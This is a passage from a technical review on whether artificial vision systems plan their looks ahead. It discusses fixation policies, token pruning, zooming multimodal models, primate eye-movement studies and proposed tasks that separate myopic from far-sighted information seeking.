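In another 2025 paper, *Emergent brain-like representations in a goal-directed neural network model of visual search*, Pourrahimi and Bashivan make the stronger claim that their search model develops "prospective fixation signals" that resemble activity in the frontal and parietal areas of the primate brain. They also derive predictions about "prospective plans" for neuroscientists to test. This is the closest published result to the proposed probe, but a signal about an upcoming fixation could be a plan, a forecast or a position in a ranking.

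The search model's training makes it less likely that its memory holds a plan. In the version that Pourrahimi and colleagues describe, the transformer first learned to locate the target from random sequences of fixations. The researchers then froze it and trained only the policy network to choose looks. The transformer could not have learned to store that policy's plans, because it stopped learning before the policy existed. In this respect, it is much like the random-location network proposed as a baseline. If the model with the prospective signals was trained the same way, any plan would have to form in its policy network, and the transformer's signals would be information that the policy might use.

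A short literature search found no published study that changed an artificial vision system's internal representation of a later look and measured the effect on the next look.

### Planned eye movements in people and monkeys

Brains provide better evidence that a later eye movement can affect the present one. *The Concurrent Programming of Saccades* reviews experiments in which people had to look at two targets in turn. The first saccade tended to land between the two, and the second target's location also affected the path of the eyes. In *Visual mislocalization during double-step saccades*, people looked at two briefly flashed targets. The pause between the saccades was sometimes only about 20 milliseconds, while starting a saccade took 159 milliseconds on average, so the second movement was probably ready before the first ended. These short pauses occurred when both saccades went in the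 same direction, but not when the second reversed the first.

Both results show that the brain can prepare two movements at once, but the experimenters had chosen the targets, so people didn't need to evaluate where to look. *Neural computations in the foveal and peripheral visual fields during active search* reports recordings from monkeys during free search, which is closer to natural looking. Attention signals for places away from the centre of gaze helped guide later saccades, but a priority map would do this with or without a plan.

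The experiment closest to the proposed intervention is in Histed and Miller's *Microstimulation of Frontal Cortex Can Reorder a Remembered Spatial Sequence* (2006). Two monkeys saw two spots appear, usually one after the other, at neighbouring positions on a ring of six. The spots disappeared, and after a one-second delay the monkeys had to look at the two remembered positions in order. During the delay, the researchers passed a current too weak to move the eyes by itself into the supplementary eye field, an area at the front of the brain that helps control voluntary eye movements.

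At 25 of the 55 sites tested, stimulation changed the order of the monkeys' looks but not their targets. With or without stimulation, the monkeys looked at a position that had not been marked on fewer than 2% of trials, and the accuracy and speed of their saccades stayed the same. In the neighbouring frontal eye field, stimulation had a significant effect at only one of 14 sites.

Stimulation changed the order in a consistent way. At each site, it made the monkeys more likely to finish in a particular zone on the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain, so when there was one spot on each side, they tended to look first at the one further from that zone. Histed and Miller argue that a pull on the first saccade alone can't explain this pattern, and that the area probably represents a sequence by where it ends. If they are right, changing the end of a planned sequence changed its first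 look, much as suppressing a second look should do in the four cells.

A ranking of places by priority could also produce this result. If stimulation lowered the priority of places near the zone, the monkeys would look there last, even without any code for the end of the sequence. The task also told the monkeys where to look, so it can't show whether they would choose a first look based on what it would let them learn from the second.

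## Policies that select image tokens or crops

Many current vision systems receive the whole image and choose which parts to keep processing, whereas a fixation policy chooses where to point a sensor. A vision transformer may drop parts of an image between its layers. A multimodal language model, which takes in both text and images, may crop a region and examine it more closely. Both make a series of choices, so an early choice can help or hurt the later ones.

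### How a network learns to drop tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. A 224 × 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide gives 196 tokens. The network usually bases its answer on an extra class token, which gathers information from the others. In every layer, each token exchanges information with all the others, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of tokens, even if many patches show only sky or wall.

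*Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced DynamicViT, an early system that learned which tokens to drop. It inserts small prediction modules before the 4th, 7th and 10th of a network's 12 layers. Each module uses a summary of a token and an average over all remaining tokens to compute the probability of keeping that token. At inference, each module keeps the 70% of remaining tokens with the highest probabilities and permanently drops the rest, so the count falls from 196 to 137, then 96, then 67.

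As with choosing a fixation, choosing whether to keep a token gives training no smooth error signal. Rao and colleagues solved this with Gumbel-Softmax, a method that draws random keep-or-drop decisions but lets training treat them as a smooth function of the probabilities. During training the dropped tokens stay in memory, and a mask prevents the others from reading them:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(P_{ij})\,G_{ij}}{\sum_k \exp(P_{ik})\,G_{ik}}.$$

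Here $P_{ij}$ is the raw score for how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. $G_{ij}$ is 0 if a module has dropped token $j$ and 1 otherwise, except that $G_{ii}$ is always 1 so that a token can attend to itself. The training loss combines the classification error, two terms that keep the network close to its original version, and a penalty for keeping the wrong share of tokens.

On a small network, this cut computation by 37% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.8% to 79.3%. For the same amount of computation, dropping tokens at random gave 77.5%, and dropping those that received the least attention from the class token gave 78.1%.

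These results are about efficiency, but the loss is computed at the end of the network, so training adjusts the first module according to how its choices affect all later layers. The module's 1.2-point lead over the attention rule could mean that it anticipates what will be useful to those layers, or that attention is a poor measure of what is informative now.

### From fixed schedules to learned ones

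DynamicViT drops the same number of tokens from every image, and Rao and colleagues had to retrain the network along with the modules that choose the tokens. *DORA* (He, Chen and Kang, 2026) leaves the network unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a small policy that decides at every layer whether to drop tokens, how many and which ones. On DeiT-B, a larger network, the policy cut computation by 38% on average (26% to 55% depending on the image), while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.8%.

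Other recent methods keep part of the schedule fixed. According to He and colleagues, RL4EViT (2025) decides about each token separately but only at preset layers, while V-Pruner (2026) searches in advance for one pattern to apply to every image. *Rényi Entropy* (2026) instead proposes a new formula for scoring tokens.

DORA's reward for the decision at layer $l$ is

$$r_l = 25\,\Delta C_l - a\,(D_l-D_{l-1}).$$

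$\Delta C_l$ is the computation that the deletions save, and $a$ is a weight that training adjusts. $D_l$ is the distance between the network's normal final prediction and its final prediction when it carries out only the deletions up to layer $l$.

The discount factor is 1, but setting it to zero would not make this training short-sighted in the way it does for FoAViS, because $D_l$ already includes the harm that a deletion does in later layers. A discount factor of 1 also counts the deletion's effect on later deletions, which matters because deleting either of two tokens may do little harm while deleting both does a lot. He and colleagues did not compare discount factors, but they tried giving the reward only at the end, which gave the same accuracy with 6% more computation. The total reward is the same either way, so this comparison tests the quality of the training signal, not how far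 ahead the training looks.

In a more relevant experiment, they kept DORA's decisions about when and how much to drop, and replaced only its choice of tokens:

| Network | DORA's choice | Random | Most similar to other tokens | Least attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeiT-B | 80.8% | 79.1% | 80.5% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B | 83.8% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| ViT-L | 85.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 83.7% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% |

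The similarity rule uses only the present activations, yet its accuracy comes within 0.3 to 0.9 points of the learned selector's. On this schedule, anything DORA's selector has learned about what later layers will use therefore adds less than a point. The schedule may even favour DORA, which learned it together with the selector. The attention rule does worse than chance on two of the four networks, so beating it is weak evidence that a selector looks ahead.

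### Tokens that matter only later

A token-dropping module would be looking ahead if it kept a token that scores low now because it will be needed in a later layer. The chess network Leela looked ahead to future moves within its layers, whereas a token-dropping module would look ahead to the later layers themselves. No new observation arrives between layers, so a plan would not have to branch on later observations.

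Some tokens do seem to become important late. Most of the evidence comes from multimodal language models, in which the question determines what matters in the image. *DIPrune* (2026) identified the most important tokens at the last of a model's 32 layers and found that many had low attention scores in early layers. *Shallow to Deep* (2026) found that dropping tokens based on their attention in the shallow layers lowers accuracy, even when the same number of tokens remains at the end.

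In *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how useful information from later layers would be for pruning image tokens. They began with 500 pairs of questions, each pair about two different objects in the same picture, such as a boat and some grass. At layer 7, the tokens that received the most attention were similar for both questions. By layer 14, they were mostly on the boat for one question and on the grass for the other.

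The researchers then ran a model twice on each input. The first run recorded the attention scores in a chosen layer, and the second kept only the 11% of image tokens with the highest scores, dropping the rest before the first layer. The model generally answered better when the scores came from middle layers than when they came from early ones. Using a later layer's scores therefore improves the choice of tokens to keep before the first layer, though running the model twice defeats the purpose of dropping tokens.

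To avoid the first run, Sun and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate a middle layer's attention from the image and question alone. For each training example, they chose the layer whose attention changed most when they replaced the question with "What is shown in this image?" One model kept 97.5% of its normal performance with 160 of its 2,880 image tokens and ran about three times as fast.

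The speed is an efficiency result, but the system looks ahead by construction, because it forecasts a later internal state and uses the forecast to decide which tokens to keep. It doesn't plan, because the predictor forecasts attention in a network that has dropped nothing and doesn't compare the outcomes of keeping different sets of tokens. The system avoids redundant choices by adding tokens one at a time and favouring those unlike the ones already chosen, but this is a greedy rule.

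For robots, "later" can also mean the point when the controller works out its movements, because it must choose tokens first. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) uses attention from recent steps, which changes little from one step to the next, to estimate which tokens the movements will require. This assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. *APS-VLA* (2026) trains its token selector partly on future visual information. This could teach the selector to forecast, but it doesn't establish that the selector represents the future when it chooses tokens.

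Dropping tokens in stages may reduce the need for foresight. In DynamicViT, dropping them in three stages gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a single large cut with the same computation. *Language-Guided Token Compression with Reinforcement Learning in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that accuracy rose as the maximum number of steps increased from one to three. The paper attributes this to the richer context for sequential decisions, but a greedy policy would also benefit from scoring the tokens again after each cut.

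### Removing and restoring single tokens

To test whether a module looks ahead, a researcher first needs to know when each token matters. Suppose the module acts at layer $l$. The researcher removes one token $j$ there, lets the network continue with all the others, and records how much the class token changes at each layer $m$ from then on:

$$e_m(j)=\frac{\lVert c_m-c_m^{-j}\rVert}{\bar e_m}.$$

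Here $c_m$ is the class token's activations after layer $m$, $c_m^{-j}$ is those activations when token $j is removed, and $\bar e_m$ is the average change from removing any one token. Dividing by this average accounts for disturbances that grow or shrink with depth. In a language model, the activations at the last word of the question could replace those of the class token.

Two tokens might both have an effect of 0.4 in the next layer, but by layer 10 the first has an effect of 2.5 while the second still has 0.4. A rule based on present effects can't tell them apart, but a module that looks ahead should keep the first. To test for this, a researcher finds many pairs of tokens with equal present effects where the module kept one and dropped the other, then swaps them so that the number of tokens stays the same. If the swaps make little difference at first but harm later layers and the final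 answer, the module's choices reflect the tokens' later effects. If the swaps make no difference on average, the module shows no sign of looking ahead.

The result depends on how the researcher measures present importance. *Rényi Entropy* reports that attention from the class token is noisy in early layers and often falls on the background, while its own formula picks out the main subject from the first layer. A token that ranks low on one measure may therefore rank high on another, so the researcher should match pairs on several measures at once.

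Removing tokens one at a time can also miss tokens that carry the same information. If two patches show the same letter, removing either one may change nothing. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) removes whole groups and tracks attention layer by layer. It found that tokens that each receive little attention can together receive a considerable share, and that removing a group leaves the distribution of attention among the rest largely unchanged. A full test should remove both single tokens and groups, and measure changes in the answer as well as in the attention.

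Even a module that passes might be following a fixed rule, such as always keeping patches that contain writing. The paired questions are a stricter test. At layer 7, attention is nearly the same for the question about the boat and the one about the grass, so a module that keeps different tokens for the two must be using something other than that attention. It might match the word "grass" to patches that look like grass, so the present scores should include that match too. Showing that the module relies on an internal forecast would still require probes and interventions, as it would for a fixation policy.

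### Models that crop and zoom

A multimodal language model with a zoom tool writes some reasoning, gives the coordinates of a box, and receives the enlarged region as a new image. It can repeat this several times before it answers. In *Walk the Talk* (2026), the images are numbered and the model can zoom in on any of them, including earlier crops, so it could narrow its view from a street to a shop to a sign, or jump between distant regions. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) gives a robot controller a similar tool.

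Narrowing the view needs little foresight, because each crop shows where the next should go. A better sign of looking ahead would be a crop that contains no part of the answer but helps the model find it, such as a map's legend.

*S1-VL* (2026) summarises how three of these models are trained. V-Thinker learns from prepared examples with several visual steps, Thyme is rewarded for correct answers and for code that runs, and DeepEyes learns to use images through reinforcement learning alone. A reward for the final answer applies to every crop in the run, just as RAM's reward applies to every look, so it could produce far-sighted habits or plans.

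But rewarding only correct answers often fails. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) explains that a model that isn't yet good at zooming does worse with the tool than without it, so it learns to stop using the tool. Developers therefore add prepared examples or a reward for zooming. Pixel Reasoner's extra reward trains it to use zoom in 30% of its attempts at each question. Qwen3-VL's training uses a larger model to estimate how many tool calls a question needs, then rewards Qwen3-VL according to how its number of calls compares with the estimate.

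A model trained this way may crop because cropping led to higher reward in training, so a long series of crops isn't evidence of a plan. *Zooming without Zooming* instead trains a model to gain the benefits of close inspection without zooming when it answers. This saves time but doesn't show how a model that does zoom chooses its crops.

### When an announced crop is part of a plan

A model's written reasoning may correctly predict its later crops without influencing them, even though it seems like an easier place to find plans than the model's activations. Suppose a model writes that it will check the sign on the left and then the clock on the right, and its next two crops show the sign and the clock. The question and the image could have led the model both to mention the clock and, later, to crop it, without the mention affecting the crop.

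The systems' designers recognise that a model's words can fail to match its crops. *Walk the Talk* aims to bridge a gap between reasoning and action, and requires the model to describe the target of every crop in detail, for instance as "the man in the red shirt". This description explains the current crop rather than announcing a later one. *S1-VL* warns that poor training data may teach models spurious associations between using tools and reasoning. The zoom training results above measure how often models use the tool and how well it works, but not how often their reasoning announces crops several steps ahead.

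To test whether an announcement guides the model's crops, a researcher would stop the model before its first crop, change "clock" to "menu" in the announcement, and let it continue. The image should contain several equally promising places for the second crop, since otherwise the model might choose the clock simply because it is the obvious choice. Rewording the announcement without changing its meaning would show how much any edit disturbs the model. If the crops stay the same after "clock" is changed to "menu", the announcement did not guide them, although the model could still have a plan in its activations.

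If the second crop moves to the menu, the text guided it. But the model may just be following an instruction that it finds in its own text, as it would if a user had written it. A more revealing test is to change the second crop in the text and see whether the first crop changes. The row of four cells is suitable for this, with crops in place of looks. If the model has written that it will crop one end and then the right-hand end, the researcher can change only the second part to "the left-hand end". A model that uses the announcement to plan should then start on the right, because the later crop will now cover the left. This would show that the model fits its first crop to the announced second one, but not that it compared several sequences before writing the announcement.

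### A language model with a simulated gaze

*Why We Look Where We Look* (Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues, May 2026) combines a multimodal language model with a moving gaze. The image is sharp near each fixation and blurred further away, and areas the system has already fixated stay sharp. After a starting fixation, the system makes four more. The researchers wanted to know whether people with no particular task look where one would expect a viewer trying to understand the scene to look.

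They trained the system to improve the model's one-sentence description of the picture. A separate program turned descriptions into lists of numbers and measured how similar the description of the blurred image was to that of the sharp one. If $S_j$ is this similarity after fixation $j$, the reward for that fixation is, apart from scaling and limits at 0 and 1,

$$R_j=S_j-\max_{k<j}S_k.$$

A fixation earns a reward only if it makes the description better than it has been so far. Each of the four fixations has its own small network, which learns by policy gradient from that fixation's reward, $R_j$, alone. As in FoAViS, no fixation gets credit for helping a later one.

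The resulting fixations resembled those of 50 people looking freely at 147 pictures. The system often looked at people, text and objects important to the scene, especially objects that someone was holding or looking at. It matched people's preferences among these categories better than versions trained to find the smallest object or classify the scene did. A version rewarded for reducing the language model's uncertainty, without access to the sharp image, did at least as well. But the original system looked at people less often than the human viewers did, and looked more at bodies than at faces.

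Murlidaran and colleagues interpret the match as evidence that people look where it helps them understand a scene, which is a claim about the purpose of looking rather than about looking ahead. As with FoAViS, the resemblance to human gaze is not evidence of planning.

Like people, the system tends to fixate near the centre first. This helps immediately because it brings the whole picture closer to the sharp part of the gaze, and the tendency weakened when the researchers reduced the blur. The central fixation therefore need not be a deliberate overview before the details. The system also couldn't adapt its first fixation to how many fixations follow, because its first network doesn't receive that information.

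## Which tasks expose far-sighted information seeking in artificial agents?

A behavioural test can reveal foresight only on tasks where a myopic policy and a far-sighted one choose differently. The two are more likely to differ when the target moves, when each look uses up limited time or travel, or when a look is useful mainly because it helps the agent decide where to look next.

### Targets that move

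Suppose a program has to say which of two rooms a person is in, once now and once a minute later, and it can use its camera only once. It already has a favoured answer, which is right with probability $c$. The person will still be in the same room a minute later with probability $q$, which is at least one half. A look settles the question at the moment the program takes it, so the expected number of right answers is

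$$\text{look now: } 1+q,\qquad \text{wait: } c+1.$$

Waiting is better when $c > q$. Suppose $c=0.9$. If the person seldom moves ($q=0.95$), the program should look now, which gives 1.95 expected right answers against 1.9 for waiting. If she moves often ($q=0.7$), it should wait, which gives 1.9 against 1.7 for looking now. A myopic policy looks now in both cases, because looking raises its present chance of being right from 0.9 to 1.

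Satsangi and colleagues simulated a larger problem of this kind. Their system tracked a person for 50 time steps but could use its cameras only 15 times. The myopic policy used the cameras as fast as it could, which put it ahead early on. The non-myopic policy saved camera use for moments when the person's position was very uncertain. The researchers concluded that planning is critically important in this setting.

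Planning helped less when the system could use a camera at every step. Satsangi and colleagues varied the probability that the person stayed in place from one step to the next. At 0.9, the non-myopic policy was only slightly better than the myopic one. Its advantage grew as they lowered the probability to 0.7 and then 0.5.

In a further experiment, the planner looked ten steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward at the tenth step still counted for 91% of its value. The gain over a one-step policy was again modest, but it increased with the number of cameras and the number of people to track. The one-step policy tended to check where a person probably was, while the far-sighted policy often checked where she might go next, and so found her sooner when she moved. The probability that the far-sighted policy gave to her most likely location rarely fell below 50%, whereas the one-step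 policy's often did.

This difference in where the policies look is more useful to an experimenter than a small difference in total reward, because it shows up in individual choices. Satsangi and colleagues' program, like Ahmad and Yu's search model, does all its planning in advance, so the difference isn't evidence of planning at the moment of decision.

### A target that punishes greedy tracking

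Loxley (2024), in *Optimal Control with Natural Images*, designed a target that penalizes greedy tracking much more heavily. A tracker follows the target across a grid and at each step can move one square up, move one square right, or stay still. Unlike the tracker, the target can also move diagonally, but it always pauses for one step first. The cost at each step is the squared distance between the tracker and the target.

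In one setting, the target repeats three moves: a pause, a diagonal move and a move straight up. A greedy tracker stays on the target's square during the pause. The diagonal move then leaves it one square behind for two steps, until the next pause lets it catch up. The optimal tracker steps aside during the pause, incurring a penalty of 1, so it can then reach the target's new square in one move. The greedy tracker therefore incurs a penalty of 2 per cycle, compared with 1 for the optimal tracker.

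In another setting, the target makes one diagonal move and then goes straight up forever. Both move one square per step, so a greedy tracker that has fallen behind never catches up. Over $N$ steps it pays $N-1$ times as much as the optimal tracker, or 29 times as much over 30 steps. Between these extremes, the target goes on moving straight up with probability $p$ after each such move, and over a long run the ratio of greedy to optimal cost is

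$$1+\frac{1}{1-p},$$

which is 2 at $p=0$ and 5 at $p=0.75$.

Even in a task built to defeat greedy policies, the greedy policy can be optimal from many starting states. With $p=0.4$ and 200 steps, Loxley found that it was optimal from 10,795 of the 21,675 possible starting states, for example when the tracker starts behind the target and can never reach it. From one distant starting state where the policies differ, the optimal tracker's expected cost was 185,870 and the greedy tracker's was 185,890. Averaging over every starting state would hide most of the effect, so the researcher should work out in advance where the two policies differ and test the system there.

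Loxley's tracker always has the target's position, so the task tests foresight in movement, not in gathering information. A version for active perception could show the target only when the camera is on the target's square, and reward the system for each step on which the target is visible. With the repeating pattern, a far-sighted system would point the camera away from the target for one step to keep it in view for the next two.

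### Looks that use up travel or a budget

When the camera itself has to move, each look also affects how far away the later ones are. Imagine a camera on a rail that sees a place only when it is directly in front of it. The target is 2 metres to the left with probability 0.4, 3 metres to the right with probability 0.3, or 4 metres to the right with probability 0.3. The best chance of finding it depends on the direction of the first look and on how far the camera may travel:

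| Travel allowed | Left first | Right first |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 metres | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 to 6 metres | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 metres | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 8 or 9 metres | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A greedy policy always goes left first, whether it ranks places by probability or by probability per metre. A planner goes left first with 3 metres, right with 4 to 6, and left again with 7 to 9. The rail is a better test than one where the planner switches direction only once, because a crude rule such as "go further when there is more time" can't reproduce two switches.

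Eye movements have a similar cost. In Vasilyev's simulation of visual search, moving the gaze by $A$ degrees and taking in the new view lasts

$$250 + 6A + 21A^{0.4}\ \text{milliseconds},$$

or about 290 milliseconds for a jump of 2 degrees and 400 for one of 15 degrees. The searcher that learned under this cost made runs of short movements in the same direction, as people also do. The one-step rule that allowed for this time, which the searcher outperformed, ignores how far each place is from wherever the searcher will want to look afterwards. Some robotics research now includes such costs in training. *ESearch-R1* (2025), for instance, treats physical movement as an expensive action that a search agent should minimise.

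A small change extends the Bellman equation for non-myopic looking to these cases. The value of the later looks, $V_{n-1}(b^{f,z})$, becomes $V_{n-1}(b^{f,z}, m')$, where $m'$ is the system's position and remaining budget after look $f$. The system chooses only among the looks it can still make. Each look therefore affects both what the system knows and which looks it can make later.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, tested planners and learned policies on problems of this form. Bayesian experimental design is the study of which measurements to take to reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity, and a look is one kind of measurement. Their planner, COPEx, considers a measurement, simulates a few possible results, chooses another measurement for each result, and repeats this to a set depth. It then takes the first measurement,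 observes the real result and plans again. COPEx therefore forms branching plans of the kind that would be hard to find with a probe.

In one task, the program had to infer a shopper's preferences by asking for comparisons between two baskets of goods. Changing the baskets from one question to the next used up a budget. Guo and colleagues compared COPEx at several depths with RL-BOED and ALINE, two learned policies. Both had trained to gain as much information as possible over a whole sequence of questions, but without this budget. The information gained before the budget ran out was:

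| Method | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 |
|---|---:|---:|
| COPEx, next question only | 5.26 | 6.12 |
| COPEx, one question further | 7.03 | 7.47 |
| COPEx, three questions further | 6.36 | 6.94 |
| RL-BOED | 4.93 | 4.98 |
| ALINE | 4.46 | 5.70 |

Looking one question further ahead raised the gain by 34% with the smaller budget and 22% with the larger. Both learned policies did worse than the myopic version of COPEx, although their training had rewarded foresight. The methods also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a policy trained to look ahead can do worse than a greedy rule under a constraint that was absent from its training.

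COPEx did worse when it planned three questions ahead than when it planned one ahead. Guo and colleagues suspect that its learned estimates of belief contain small errors that build up along each simulated sequence. A system that does plan ahead can therefore score below a shallower planner, so a poor score doesn't prove that a system isn't planning.

The measurement budget also matters. In a set of tasks about learning an unknown function, planning clearly helped with a budget of about 10 measurements. With about 20, the myopic version did just as well, because the limit affected only the last few choices. Tests for foresight should therefore use small budgets.

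### A look that is useful only for the next one

Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, built the Cube-NM dataset specifically so that myopic choice would fail. The dataset is for active feature acquisition, in which a program pays for each piece of data about a case, such as a medical test, before it classifies the case. In Cube-NM, some of the data reveal only the context, which carries no information about the right class but identifies which block of the other data is informative. The context works like the arrow in the picture with a digit in one corner.

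An experimenter can make the difference in cost between myopic and non-myopic policies as large as needed by adding contexts. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that the myopic policy's cost grows in proportion to the number of contexts, while the non-myopic policy's cost is constant for two or more contexts.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) turns Cube-NM into a diagnosis game for a small language model, with 32 diseases, three equally likely contexts and 25 tests. Each context has its own eight informative tests, and the remaining test reveals the context. The researchers trained one copy of the model with a reward for the information gained from the next test, and another with a reward that also counted the information gained from the test after it.

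The second copy learned to choose the context test first almost every time. After one test, its data identified the disease in 3.1% of cases, no better than guessing, compared with 5.2% for the one-step copy. By the third test it was ahead, 27.1% to 21.9%, and after five tests it led 75.0% to 30.2%. Kriz and colleagues trained each copy only once, but the gap is large and appears where the theory predicts.

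Their proof shows that the context test has a positive value when the reward covers two steps. For the test to be the best choice, its value must also beat the alternatives. If $g_{\text{known}}$ is the gain from the best test once the context is known, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gains from two tests chosen without checking the context first, the condition is

$$\gamma\, g_{\text{known}} > g_1+\gamma\, g_2.$$

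Anyone who designs a similar task should check this inequality, since a planner would otherwise be right to skip the context test.

The result shows that training can produce a far-sighted policy, but not that the model plans. The researchers shuffled the names of the tests only once, before training, so the model could learn that one name is a good first choice and pick it first in every game. Shuffling the names before each game and describing what each test does would remove this shortcut.

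A wide view can serve the same purpose as the context test. A wide view of a printed page may be too blurred to read but still show where the paragraphs are. If the task is to find a word, this view doesn't help immediately, so a greedy policy would skip it and zoom in on an arbitrary spot. An experimenter could test a system like AdaGlimpse, which starts with a wide view, by blurring that view until it shows only the layout and checking whether the system still starts with it.

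### Tests of language-model and embodied agents

Open-ended questioning seems to leave much less room for foresight than Cube-NM. Kriz and colleagues also trained models to play Twenty Questions, with rewards that covered one, two or three questions, and compared them from the same 180 positions. The model rewarded over two questions gained 0.0020 nats less information per question than the model rewarded over one when measured one question ahead (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but 0.0062 more over two questions and 0.0116 more over three.

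We would expect a far-sighted policy to make a small early sacrifice and gain later. But the largest such gain is only about 3.5% of the 0.33 nats per question that the one-step model gained in full games, and the model trained on three questions made no early sacrifice.

The researchers also had GPT-5 propose four questions at each of many points in the game and simulated how play would continue after each question. At the start of a game, the question with the best immediate gain was also the best over the next few questions in only 20–40% of cases. This rose to 60–70% after eight to ten questions. Chance would give about 25% with four candidates, so the greedy choice seems a poor guide to the far-sighted one early in the game. But some of the disagreement must be noise, because the estimates rest on only eight simulated continuations per question.

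Other tests measure skills that a greedy agent could also have. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) has language models ask questions about hidden ships in a version of Battleship. It scores each question by the information expected from that question alone, and its best method reaches 94.2% of the maximum. The context test in Cube-NM would score zero on this measure. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose the single most informative next viewpoint, which is a one-step task by definition.

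Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, come closer to a test of purposeful looking. They placed 23 models that handle images and text in real indoor scenes, represented by linked photographs. A model could make up to 40 moves before it answered several questions about the scene. The researchers then gave the same model views from a random walk of the same maximum length, and views from the shortest route that shows everything it needs. The overall scores of three models were:

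| Model | Own exploration | Random walk | Shortest route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.2 | 56.9 | 73.4 |

The comparison favors the random walk because a model saw all the walk's views together, but could keep only the starting picture and its eight most recent views while exploring on its own. When Liu and colleagues limited the random walk to the same recent views, the strongest models' own exploration beat it by 12 to 26 points. These models do explore purposefully, but they lose much of the information they find.

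A greedy explorer that always headed for the nearest unseen object would also beat a random walk, so beating one isn't evidence of foresight. The benchmark's data already include which objects are visible from each position, so it would be fairly easy to add a greedy route as a third reference. The most informative scenes would be those where going to the nearest object first makes the whole route much longer.

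*E3VS-Bench* (2026) also finds that current models struggle to plan viewpoints in 3D scenes, using questions that take more than one view to answer. Needing several views doesn't separate far-sighted policies from short-sighted ones either, unless the best first view depends on the later ones.

*EviSeek* (2026) describes an agent that commits to several actions at once by choosing an "intent", which a program turns into a series of movements. It answered 53.08% of 3,436 questions correctly in simulated environments, compared with 50.84% for a version that chose one movement at a time. Both could take up to 30 steps, but the version with intents averaged 17.5 and the other 13.3. The extra exploration could explain the whole gain, so the comparison doesn't establish that committing to several actions helps.

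*Thinking in 360°* (2025) provides some evidence that searching a panorama by turning the view does not reward far-sighted habits. When given more turns at test time, agents trained on short searches did as well as agents trained on 10-turn searches. If the task rewarded far-sighted habits, we would expect training on longer searches to help.

### A set of tests

No single task can separate a myopic policy, a trained far-sighted habit and a planner, but a set of four could go a long way. The three kinds of policy should respond as follows:

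| Change to the task | Myopic policy | Far-sighted habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of looks or amount of travel | Keeps the same first look | Changes its first look between amounts it trained on | Changes its first look whenever the best sequence changes |
| Speed of the target | Looks at once, mostly where the target probably is | Keeps the timing that suited the speeds in training | Waits, or checks where the target may go, when the speed makes this worthwhile |
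| First look that only guides a later one | Skips it | Takes it, even when it has become useless | Takes it only if enough looks remain to use it |
| Budgets and layouts absent from training | Follows the same rule as before | Loses its advantage, and may do worse than the myopic policy | Keeps its advantage if it can still predict what looks will reveal |

The rail suits the first test because a planner's choice reverses twice. The two rooms suit the second because they give an exact prediction. With a confidence of 0.9, a planner should switch from looking to waiting when the chance that the person stays put falls below 0.9. The system must be able to learn the target's speed, either from an input or by watching the target beforehand. A stationary target with no gain from waiting is a useful control, because all three policies should look immediately.

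The most informative trials in the third test are those where the guiding look is useless. The experimenter could allow only one look, or mark some arrows as broken with a sign that the system has already seen. A planner should then go straight to a corner. A system acting from habit may still look at the arrow, as the two-step model in Cube-NM presumably would if it had only one test. The reward must depend on the digit alone, so that a greedy policy has no reason to look at the arrow.

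The fourth test best distinguishes a planner from a system that has learned a habit. When the camera on the rail can travel 7 metres, it should go left first. If the experimenter moves the left-hand place one metre further out, the camera can no longer visit both sides, so it should go right for a 0.6 chance instead of left for a 0.4 chance. The greedy policy goes left in both cases. A system that learned "with 7 metres, go left" would also choose wrongly in the new layout, while a planner would use the distances to work out that it should now go right.

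Loxley's experiments show how much a stored policy can depend on its training examples. His network learned to estimate the future cost of each state. When he trained it on 78% of all states, its policy remained optimal from the starting states that mattered, because a tracker never reaches the other 22% from those states. When he left out more, performance quickly got worse.

The tests should also measure how well an agent chooses where to look separately from how well it uses what it sees. Schütz and colleagues do this by giving the data that each policy collects to the same external classifier. The memory losses in Liu and colleagues' benchmark are another reason to do this, since an agent might choose an excellent first look but forget what it saw before the information becomes useful.

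### Telling the system how many looks remain

Many fixation policies can't be given the first test without changes, because their input doesn't include how many looks remain. The same problem can arise in AFABench, where some learning methods train with a penalty for each piece of data and no fixed limit, and researchers can impose a limit afterwards.

In FoAViS, the signal could be an extra layer on the memory grid with the same value in every cell, and that value would vary between images during training. The discount factor would have to be above zero, because otherwise training would not reward the policy for using the signal. A copy trained with a discount factor of zero would be a good control. If its first look also changed with the value, the change would be a side effect of the extra input.

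Training should leave out some numbers of looks, such as 4 when the system has practised with 2, 3, 5 and 6. In the layouts used to test the missing number, the best first look should differ from the best one for 3 and from the best one for 5, so that the system can't succeed by copying its behaviour for a neighbouring number. An agent built on a language model can read the number in its instructions, which should be worded neutrally because a phrase like "only two looks left" might by itself change the agent's behaviour.

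If researchers can't add an input, separate copies trained with different numbers of looks could at least show whether the task rewards foresight.

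## Which part of the system would hold the plan?

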